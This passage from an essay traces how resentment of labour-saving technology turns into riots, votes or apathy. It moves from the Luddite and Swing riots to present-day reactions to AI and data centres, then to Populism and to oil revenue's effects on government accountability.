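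Kirk (2025), in *EP Thompson's moral economy and legacy*, explains Thompson's idea of a moral economy. Old laws and customs required magistrates to ensure that the poor could buy corn in the open market when it was scarce. These rules also treated millers and bakers as servants of the community, who should earn a fair allowance rather than whatever profit they could get. When dealers hoarded grain or raised prices in a shortage, crowds sometimes enforced the rules themselves. In Thompson's account, high prices and unemployment were important causes of the riots but not sufficient ones, because the rioters also believed they were defending established rights.

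These standards resemble the reference transaction in modern surveys, but statutes had once backed them. Thompson objected to applying the term "moral economy" to just any set of values, because then "we will be turning up moral economies everywhere". The fairness account is likewise more convincing when people appeal to a definite rule that existed before the dispute.

Several laws protected textile workers. A 1563 law let magistrates set wages, and other laws required apprenticeships. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes how Parliament removed the remaining protections in the woollen trades in 1809, then ended the apprenticeship laws and the magistrates' power to set wages in 1814. Griffin considers 1809 a pivotal moment. Workers sent mass petitions, one of which supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, but got no meaningful help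 from the government. Soldiers shot two weavers dead at a mass meeting in Manchester. Weavers won a 20% raise by striking, but lost it when trade slackened in late 1810.

In the late 1770s, Parliament rejected a bill to regulate Nottinghamshire knitters' wages and the use of apprentices. The knitters then destroyed about 300 knitting frames belonging to Samuel Need, a businessman who had given evidence against them.

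These cases suggest that people are more likely to turn to violence when lawful complaints fail. The timing does not prove this, because food prices soared and wages fell shortly before the Luddite attacks began. Most of the early frame breaking also took place in villages, where trade unions and appeals to the law had never been as important as in Nottingham itself, according to research by the historian Matthew Roberts that Griffin accepts. The loss of legal protection may explain the anger of organised workers better than it explains the actions of many frame breakers.

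### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers traditionally threshed grain by hand, beating it with flails to separate it from its husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers could employ women and boys to run it. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began destroying the machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents, among them arson, looting and attacks on officials.

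Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in Board of Agriculture surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

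Riots were about twice as likely in parishes with a recorded threshing machine, but nearly three quarters of those parishes had no riot. Only about one parish in twenty had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes with riots had none on record. Gaps in the records probably explain much of this, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements.

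The comparison alone cannot show that machines caused riots. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else, such as a large number of poor labourers, could also have affected both the number of machines and the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many machines a parish has but influences riots in no other way. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' mood.

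After adjusting for differences such as population density and distance from the first riots, they found that a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the number of riots caused by each machine was

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4.

The simple comparison, with the same adjustments, gives only 0.39 riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to the problems described above, including the missing machines. Wrongly counting many parishes with machines as having none makes the two groups look more alike than they were, so the simple estimate is too low.

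However, the figure of 6.4 is for each *recorded* machine. If the records include only one machine in nine everywhere, as the 320 parishes suggest, the true difference between heavy and light soil would be about 0.3 machines, and each real machine would have caused about 0.7 riots. The estimate of 6.4 also seems too high as a guide to the total, because at that rate the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused about 3,800 riots, and the data contain only about 3,000. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 9.5, so a lower and more plausible figure is well within it.

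Soil might have affected riots in other ways, for instance if a poor wheat harvest hurt labourers most in wheat-growing parishes. But heavy soil was not related to unrest before 1830, to spending on poor relief or to the share of people working in agriculture, which makes it less likely that parishes with heavy soil were simply more rebellious. The finding that threshing machines made riots more likely is therefore much more certain than any estimate of how many riots each machine caused.

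The machines probably had this effect by taking away winter work. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but these figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter, since winter unemployment averaged 12.8% in their data. The machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when there was no threshing to do.

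Labourers' other ways of supporting themselves also mattered. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. They come from simple comparisons because the soil method did not work well in smaller samples.

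The result for towns favours the material explanation, since nearby mills could offer labourers other work but did not make threshing machines any fairer. The result for enclosure fits either explanation, because enclosure made labourers poorer and also took away something they thought was theirs by custom.

### Why the riots came when they did

Many farmers had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them. A farm at Bignor in West Sussex had installed one almost 40 years before the county's riots. The machines alone therefore cannot explain why the riots happened in 1830. Griffin points out that the main outbreaks of machine breaking, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, coincided with economic crises. A royal commission that investigated the Swing riots in 1834 attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the others to agitators or beer shops.

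Workers' living standards had also improved little for a long time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. He calculates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, nearly as large a fall as the American one since 1960. The share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

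Other economic historians dispute these figures. Allen acknowledges that Gregory Clark, who uses different estimates of wages and output, thinks workers gained more than owners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds from newer data that labour's share of income changed little. Both of Crafts's findings can be true if the prices of what workers bought rose faster than the prices of what they produced. Workers would then have had good reason to feel left behind even though owners were not taking a larger share. Whichever account is right, a decades-long trend cannot explain why labourers rioted in one particular autumn.

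Opportunity helps explain how the riots spread. Magistrates sentenced the first machine breakers from Kent's Elham Valley to only four days in jail, although the law allowed seven years' transportation to a penal colony. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as approval. Aidt and Franck cite research showing that the riots then spread along the main roads, as labourers saw or heard about others rioting.

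Beliefs about fairness are more useful for explaining how the rioters behaved. The Elham labourers first warned farmers to stop using their machines, and destroyed machines only when farmers ignored the warning. In several counties, groups asked to be paid for the "work" of breaking a machine. Where there were few machines, crowds attacked other symbols of their poverty and destroyed two Hampshire workhouses.

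Many people who were not labourers sympathised with the machine breakers. Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on any Luddite. In 1830, some farmers left their machines out for the rioters to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, had to remind the magistrates that machines deserved as much legal protection as any other property.

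This sympathy is some evidence of a shared moral standard, but self-interest could explain part of it. Farmers may have given up a machine to save their barns from arson. Small farmers also had trouble competing with large farmers who could afford the machines, and in 1822 a Norfolk farmer named Goose bribed men to break a machine.

On the whole, hardship and opportunity explain the time and place of the riots better than fairness does. Ideas of fairness help explain which machines people broke, what they demanded and why their neighbours protected them.

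### Force and broken promises

The government responded to the Luddites with 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In February 1812, the Frame Breaking Act raised the maximum penalty for breaking a frame from 14 years' transportation to death. Knitters in the Midlands kept breaking frames into March. Horn reports that the courts hanged more than 30 Luddites in 1812 and 1813. After the Swing riots, special courts in five counties sentenced 227 people to death, though most escaped execution. Across the country, the authorities executed 19 people, imprisoned 644 and transported 505.

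Employers and parishes also made concessions but often failed to keep them. In March 1811, a public meeting in Nottingham agreed to restore the old piece rates, and the knitters stayed fairly quiet for a while. Later agreements broke down because some employers ignored them, and the attacks resumed. In December 1830, labourers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates to complain that their parish had already gone back on a deal. These are examples of the commitment problem, since employers had much less reason to keep paying once the soldiers arrived.

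Machine breaking delayed the use of some machines. In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the 1840s. Horn also reports that attacks in Leicester discouraged mechanised spinning there for a generation, and that gig mills, which raised the surface of woollen cloth, did not return to parts of the West Country until after 1815. But the West Country was already losing its cloth trade to Yorkshire, so the delay may not have saved many jobs for long.

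### A different response in France

Horn argues that machine breaking had a greater effect in France than in England because it was part of a revolution. Around Rouen in 1789, crowds destroyed more than 700 spinning machines, beginning on the day Parisians stormed the Bastille. In Troyes that September, rioters killed the mayor after posters accused him of favouring machines. The next day, the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Several firms then quietly dropped plans to buy English machines, and local businessmen later said they had feared more riots.

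The French authorities also used force, and hanged six people for one of the Rouen riots. But they could not protect factory owners as reliably as the British state. The English inventor James Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, a county notorious for machine breaking, after crowds in Lancashire wrecked his spinning machines. Jacques Sauvade, who made forks by machine, eventually left the French metalworking city of Saint-Étienne for a region where workers would accept his methods.

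Horn presents his explanation of the British side as provisional, and France had many other difficulties after 1789. The comparison still suggests Britain mechanised faster partly because its government could overpower resistance, not because its workers thought the new arrangements fairer. Horn quotes Thompson's judgement that by 1816 the English people "were held down by force".

### Reform in 1832

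The Swing riots also affected national politics. They took place between two general elections. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament, which the Whigs and more radical MPs supported and nearly all Tories opposed. The reformers' average share of seats in English constituencies rose from 43% to 57%.

Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 constituencies. Reformers gained more where there had been more riots nearby, even after allowing for their earlier support there. The riots explain about half of the national gain by the most cautious estimate, and possibly all of it by other methods. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, so the riots probably did not just happen in places that already favoured reform.

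Aidt and Franck think the riots made voters fear a revolution. Parliamentary reform was also a more credible concession than a wage increase because it was harder to take back. However, they found that the riots had less influence on sitting MPs. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (2019), they studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on how MPs voted, but rural unrest did not, and peaceful campaigning played an important part.

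The Great Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. It gave the vote to more property owners and better-off tenants, but not to the farm labourers whose riots had frightened the voters. The labourers gained less. In many districts they could keep threshing by hand for about another ten years, and some landowners began renting them small plots to grow food.

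## How resentment of automation becomes votes, protest or nothing

For resentment of automation to affect politics, people have to notice what caused their loss, blame somebody for it, find a leader or organisation to take up the complaint, and act together. The labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 knew which machine had taken their winter work and which farmer owned it, but people who lose work to software often do not know which program took it or who owns it. An office clerk may hear only that her employer is restructuring, and a graduate who cannot find a first job may never learn that AI now does that work.

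### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

In 2016, few Americans thought of automation as a political problem. When the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

Workers in that survey whose occupations were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration, after adjustment for education, income, party and nationalism. The pattern held even among people in jobs that imports hardly threaten, such as teaching, firefighting and waiting tables. This suggests that many were blaming the wrong cause, although the survey measured their views on trade and immigration, not whom they held responsible for their own insecurity. Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*,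 reports a similar result from six advanced economies, where people who had lost out from automation blamed migrants for their material worries.

How people react to a job loss depends on what they think caused it. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that public discussion in the United States in 2018 still attributed lost manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. In two experiments, she varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. This affected their support for international trade, how strong their negative emotions were, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. Even a single job lost to trade gave white Americans a stronger sense of national superiority. The reaction Mutz describes is closer to feeling threatened as a nation than to judging that somebody's profits are unfair.

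Correcting misplaced blame seems hard. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how many jobs automation threatened, and they remained as hostile to trade and immigration as before, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). This is compatible with Mutz's result, because telling people why a particular job disappeared can shape their reaction to that loss even if a general forecast about robots may do little to change opinions they already hold.

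Politicians also have reasons to blame trade and immigration rather than automation. A tariff or a border wall sounds like a remedy, but few voters would give up cash machines to save bank tellers' jobs. A factory's move abroad makes the news, while automation that cuts a few jobs each year may never be reported.

AI could be easier to turn into a political issue than earlier automation was. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, point out that AI threatens better-educated and better-paid workers, and that politicians have learned from the fight over trade how much support an economic shock can bring them. In their November 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians, 37.5% were "Substituters", who expected companies to profit from AI while workers and consumers lost. Compared with the optimists, Substituters were keener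 to tax and regulate AI but also keener to reduce immigration, even though they saw AI as the cause of the losses. These views may be consistent, since someone who expects jobs to become scarce has a selfish reason to want fewer competitors.

### Losers and winners at the ballot box

In 2021, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig published a study of robots and voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used employment patterns from before the robots arrived to estimate which occupation each person would probably have had, because someone who lost a car factory job to a robot may now be driving a taxi, and their current job would not show their exposure. They combined this estimate with how easily a machine could do that occupation's work and how fast the country was adopting robots. People who were more exposed by this measure were more likely to support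 the radical right.

Radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, so these votes are consistent with misplaced blame. The votes could also be a protest against whoever was in power. Either way, the voters were not clearly asking the owners of the robots to share their profits.

Technology also increases support for governments among the workers it benefits. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 as their industries invested in computers and software. They compared the same people over time, so lasting differences between, say, bankers and builders cannot explain the results. Workers with a middling or high education earned more as their industries digitalised. They also became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support the party in government. The researchers found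 some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists, but the workers who benefited outnumbered them.

This favours the material explanation, since better pay is enough to explain why the office workers who gained from computers supported the government, whatever they thought of the fortunes made in technology. It also suggests a danger for governments during an AI transition, because these workers do much of the writing, coding and analysis that AI agents can now do. If their pay falls, a government could lose some of its most reliable supporters and gain opponents who are used to voting.

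Other people may do nothing. Voters tend to think that governments can do more about imports than about automation, so those who lose work to a machine may see little point in voting about it.

### Wanting action without taking it

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how far people would go to influence policy on AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most knew little about the technology. Given three descriptions of how language models work, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Even so, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

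The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictional politician or, in the control group, nothing. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, and whether politicians should intervene.

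In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Only about 1% of the sample therefore signed the pessimistic petition, which opposed AI's effects on workers.

The gap between promises and signatures probably exaggerates public apathy, because the polling company allowed a link to the petitions only at the end of the survey, when many people would have been keen to leave. Battiston and colleagues calculate that even a 3% signing rate across the population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

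The table gives the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one, which is the kind an opponent of AI would use, had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign, though it increased demand for intervention. The experiment therefore gives AI's opponents little reason to keep quiet, but also little reason to expect that a pessimistic speech will lead people to protest. The researchers could not link the real signatures to the statements, so the last column measures only intentions. When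 they resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

The statements were about jobs, working conditions and productivity. None tested the effect of a politician accusing particular owners of taking more than their share. In Jeffrey's British survey, rhetoric about the rich gaining at workers' expense increased support for several redistributive policies, which suggests that such accusations could matter.

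Reading the statements did not make people more worried about losing their own jobs, so concern for others may explain why their views on policy changed. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, found similar evidence in Britain. In July 2023, they asked 1,041 working-age people to do three realistic office tasks and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those encouraged to use it were no more afraid for their own jobs and thought better of AI, but they supported progressive social policies more strongly and placed themselves further left. They may have thought it unfair that others would suffer through no fault of their own. Self-interest could still play some part, since widespread unemployment can harm people who keep their jobs, for example by increasing crime.

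Fear of job losses can also make people less willing to take part in politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,097 people in 38 European countries and found that those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in political questions about technology. To test whether the belief caused these attitudes, they had Americans and Britons read about a future in which AI either replaced workers or created jobs. According to the University of Vienna, where two of the three researchers work, those who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI.

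The American experiment had only 400 participants. It also compared a gloomy story with a hopeful one, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in trust came from the gloomy story lowering it and how much from the hopeful story raising it.

This differs from the petition experiment, in which an optimistic message reduced people's willingness to act and a pessimistic one did not, perhaps because the two studies measured different kinds of action. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may be willing to sign a petition but see no point in joining a public discussion about how to develop AI. If Granulo and colleagues are right, people could be losing faith in democracy without protesting, and politicians could easily mistake their silence for consent.

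### Data centres in 2026

In the United States, opposition to data centres has affected both construction and elections. Lichtenberg reports a count by the research project Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, matching the total for all of 2025. The count includes delays, so companies may still build many of these projects. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. By August, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running advertisements against data centres, and some Republicans were distancing themselves from policies they had once supported. Senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had both called for a halt to new construction. Opponents then won nearly all of November's local ballot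 measures on data centres, so they had the support of many voters as well as activists.

Battiston and colleagues explained why parties were avoiding AI, but American parties have since stopped avoiding data centres. This shift is compatible with the researchers' findings about individuals, since nearly two thirds of their respondents already wanted politicians to act. Many may have done little because it is hard to know what to demand on AI, or from whom. Both are much clearer with a data centre, which has an address and an owner. Its neighbours already know each other, and a council or a ballot measure can stop it. An unemployed copywriter in the same town has no equivalent way to stop companies from using AI to write.

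Violence needs no organisation and far fewer people than a ballot campaign, so the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is weak evidence of what the public thinks. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, but a fear this common cannot explain why one person turns to violence and the rest do not. Nottinghamshire's machine breakers had neighbours who refused to inform on them, and similar sympathy for people who attack AI executives would be a much more serious warning than the attack itself.

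Street protests also need only a small minority. If 3% of a city of a million joined a march, there would be 30,000 marchers, and the other 97% could have stayed home for any reason. Data Center Watch counts projects, not marches or attacks, so its figures are evidence of growing backlash, but we can't use them to judge whether unrest is growing too.

### Power bills, land and wealth

Many complaints about data centres are about their local effects. In a Politico poll described by Lichtenberg, the share of Americans who believed that data centres raise electricity bills grew from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. About 60% said the projects cost more than they give back. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres grew over roughly the same period, while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not get significantly worse. We would expect this if people had become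 more worried about bills, water or noise but had not changed their minds about AI, though two trends over the same few months cannot prove that one caused the other.

A complaint about a bill can also be a complaint about fairness. Suppose a power company spends $100 million on new lines for a data centre and recovers half of it by charging 500,000 households $100 each. Some people will object because they need the $100, and others because they are paying part of the costs of the very rich company that owns the data centre. Making the owner pay for all the lines would satisfy both groups. Anyone who still opposed the data centre would have another reason, such as the loss of farmland, a dislike of AI or resentment of the owner's wealth. Polls that ask only whether people oppose a data centre cannot separate these reasons.

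The think tank Third Way argues that Americans oppose data centres less because of how they feel about AI than because they are angry at large corporations and government and distrust them. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) quotes this argument to support a fund that would pay the public a share of AI's gains. He takes it to mean that voters fear fortunes built on workers' losses. That goes further than the sentence he quotes, since people can distrust a company because they think it will pollute their water or lie about its plans, without thinking its profits are undeserved.

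In a King's College London poll from May 2026 that Byrne cites, 65% of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. Yet Byrne writes that Britain can still avoid an American-style backlash, so a widespread belief that the gains will be shared unfairly does not seem to be enough to cause one. British residents may also have fewer chances to vote on a particular building.

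Local decision-making in the United States could also hide anger about wealth. Residents can often vote on a building permit but rarely on whether a founder should own $100 billion, so someone angry about the fortune may vote against the data centre instead. The success of these campaigns therefore doesn't rule out strong resentment of AI wealth, but it isn't good evidence of that resentment either.

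### Free Silver and the railroads

Technological disruption once produced a large American movement against concentrated wealth. In the late nineteenth century, railroads made it cheap to ship crops across the country, which exposed farmers to competitors hundreds of miles away. The People's Party, or Populists, became a national party in 1892 with strong support from farmers.

In *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026) measured how much more competition each county faced because transport costs fell between 1870 and 1890. Where that increase was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) larger, the People's Party won nearly three percentage points more of the vote in the 1894 congressional elections. The effect was concentrated in counties that specialised heavily in particular crops, where farmers had less to fall back on.

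The Populists described their losses as theft. Their 1892 platform, adopted in Omaha and discussed in W. W. Norton's *The Populist Challenge*, said the fruits of millions of people's labor were "boldly stolen to build up colossal fortunes for a few". The Bill of Rights Institute's *Ignatius Donnelly and the 1892 Populist Platform* lists their demands, including a graduated income tax, government ownership of the railroads and a currency independent of private banks. The platform also called for restrictions on immigration, so blaming the rich did not stop the Populists from turning against foreigners.

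The movement's most famous demand was free silver, the unlimited minting of silver coins, which would have increased the money supply and raised prices. If a farmer borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel and the price then fell to 50 cents, he would have to sell 2,000 bushels to repay the loan instead of 1,000. The lender's $1,000 would buy twice as much wheat as before, without the lender doing anything to earn it. Hardship and a sense of injustice were therefore closely connected. The election results indicate that the movement was strongest where railroads did the most economic damage, but we cannot tell from them whether farmers would have accepted the same losses if they had thought the railroad fortunes fair.

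Farmers also blamed the railroads for charging too much, but the damage Anelli and colleagues measured came from transport getting cheaper. The farmers were right that the railroads were hurting them, but perhaps wrong about the main way.

Populist parties today more often promise to keep foreigners out than to tax the rich. Morelli (2024), in *The Politics of Populist Promises*, attributes this partly to tight government budgets. Insecure voters who no longer trust politicians' judgement look for simple promises they can check. A government with high taxes and strict budget rules cannot convincingly promise redistribution, which is expensive, but it can promise to close a border, which looks affordable. In the 1890s, the US federal government had much more room to expand. Anelli and colleagues argue that the main parties could therefore credibly adopt Populist demands, and that the movement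 dissolved because they did.

The dates make this last claim less certain. The Democrats took up free silver in 1896 and nominated William Jennings Bryan for president, but he lost by 51% to 46.7%. The result secured the gold standard for a generation, according to VoxEU's *Populists at the polls*. Milestone Documents' *Populist Party* dates the amendment that legalised the federal income tax to 1913, five years after the People's Party had dissolved. Most of its supporters had left long before they got what they wanted. Having a major party argue for their demands may have been enough to draw them away, but crop prices also recovered after 1896, which would have weakened the movement even without concessions.

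Anelli and colleagues think governments now lack the fiscal room to respond as they did then. That could change if AI greatly increased national income and governments could tax the gains. A promise to share the wealth would be easier to believe, and politicians competing for angry voters could offer them something besides closed borders.

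## What oil revenue does to accountability and conflict

If AI gave governments the money to keep large promises of redistribution, most of that money would come from a few companies and their owners. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend on a narrow source of income, and many of them serve their citizens badly. Researchers have debated for decades whether oil is to blame.

### The rentier state

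A rentier state gets most of its income from rent, usually on oil or gas sold abroad, instead of from taxing its people. According to the standard argument, oil money lets a government collect less tax, so it needs its people's consent less, because they cannot pressure it by refusing to pay. Citizens who pay little tax also take less interest in how officials spend the budget, so waste and corruption go unpunished.

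Oil money seems to replace taxes only partly. Princeton's Andlinger Center describes research in which every 1% of GDP earned from resources was associated with a drop of 0.2 percentage points in tax revenue as a share of GDP. On that estimate, a country that earns 20% of its GDP from oil would collect about 4% of GDP less in tax than a similar country with no oil revenue. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them resource revenue. The districts that received it spent more but did not lower local taxes.

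The claim about consent comes from theories of how rulers bargain with taxpayers. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Lien argued in 1985 that governments make policy concessions to the people they want to tax, especially those who can move their assets elsewhere. Merchants can leave, so a ruler has more reason to bargain with them than with landowners, whose fields can be taxed without their consent.

Citizens might watch tax money more closely than oil money for several reasons. People usually mind losing a dollar they earned more than missing out on a dollar of oil money they never held. They may also feel they have more influence over a government that depends on their taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross thinks people compare what they pay with what they get. By that comparison, a family has reason to complain if it pays $1,000 in tax for services worth $600, but not if it gets the same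 services for free.

### Do people watch taxes more closely than windfalls?

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this in Blora, an Indonesian district that is funded mainly by central government transfers and was expecting a lot of oil money. Her 2012 dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, describes how canvassers visited 1,863 adults at home before a local election in 2010, paid them for their time and asked them to plan how they would spend the money.

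People in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah (about $1) and kept it. The canvasser laid out a separate 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person, and explained that 8,000 of it came from central transfers, natural resources and other windfalls. People in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah but had to give up 4,000 as a simulated tax. The canvasser then added 6,000 from other sources to the 4,000. Both groups therefore kept the same amount and saw a budget of the same size.

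Canvassers also told a random half of each group how the district spent its money, including that only about 30% went directly to programmes and services for citizens. At the end, everyone got a postcard they could use to tell the district government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox about ten minutes away.

| | Windfall group | Tax group |
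|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the budget, without spending facts | 73% | 77% |
| Wanted to learn more about the budget, with spending facts | 79% | 85% |
| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Critical minus satisfied postcards, without spending facts | 71% | 77% |
| Critical minus satisfied postcards, with spending facts | 78% | 75% |

Overall, 81% of the tax group wanted to learn more about the budget, compared with 76% of the windfall group. The tax also made people more critical of the government, but only if they had not heard the spending facts. It did not make people more likely to return the postcard. Hearing the spending facts for a few minutes increased interest in the budget by seven or eight percentage points in both groups, more than the tax did. When Loomas and colleagues re-ran Paler's data and code in 2022, they reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

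De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, found no such difference in Ghana and Uganda. They told 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans that a large sum was coming and would be used to improve people's lives. They varied only whether the money came from oil, taxes, foreign aid to the government or foreign aid to charities. People could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, and donate part of their survey payment to watchdog groups.

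About half the people in each country signed the petition in their own name, and 48% of Ghanaians and 57.5% of Ugandans donated. But when the money went to the government, they were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or aid. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the three. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests this is because value-added tax is hard to notice as part of the price of goods, and because people feel strongly that all public money belongs to them.

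The studies probably disagree because only Paler took cash from people who had just earned it. De la Cuesta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people react to such a loss. Their prompt was also easy to forget. About 30% of participants could not later name the source of the money, although the result was the same among those who could.

A sense of ownership could explain both results. Paler's tax made people more likely to feel that the budget belonged to citizens, while Ghanaians and Ugandans may have felt the same way about oil without paying anything. If so, people who thought AI revenue was theirs, perhaps because their writing had helped to train the models, would watch it closely. Most would learn about it from a large figure in the news, as Ghanaians did with oil, so clear public accounts might increase scrutiny more than the choice of tax would.

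### The dispute over oil and dictatorship

People can want to hold a government to account and still be unable to. The broader claim that oil wealth weakens democracy is part of the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than their wealth would suggest. Ross's 2001 study, which made the political version famous, found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic.

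In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that relying on oil and other natural resources makes countries less democratic. We can learn little about oil's effect by comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, because the two countries differed in many ways before either produced oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no general tendency for this to happen.

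In a 2014 reply, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen argued that averaging over a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Rulers had enough money to do without their citizens' support only after governments nationalised the industry. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data to allow for this change, Ross and Andersen found that oil had made democratisation less likely since about 1980. Their account explains the conflicting results well, but it also means that the evidence for the curse comes from only a few decades.

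Economists disagree about the economic version of the resource curse too. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, calls the United States the "last big petrostate" and thinks this is bad for everyone. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, replies that experience in America, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that more oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing.

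Even if oil does harm on average, countries with similar resources can turn out very differently. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence. Its parliament gave mineral rights to the nation instead of the tribes, although some of the richest deposits lay on the land of President Seretse Khama's people. The government took a large share of the profits and spent much of it on schools, roads and clinics. Botswana had one of the world's fastest-growing economies for decades and held regular elections throughout. In 2024, the party that had governed since independence lost and handed over power peacefully.

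Botswana had an elected parliament and working courts before it had diamond money, which may be why the money did less harm. But it is also a small country. Its income is still among the most unequally distributed in the world, so its stability cannot be due to an equal distribution of income.

Autocracies with similar resource income also differ in how well their citizens fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 of resource rent per person from 1995 to 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. By their account, Oman's ruler provided clinics because he had reason to fear a revolt, regardless of what he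 thought was fair.

### Why oil booms and coffee booms have opposite effects

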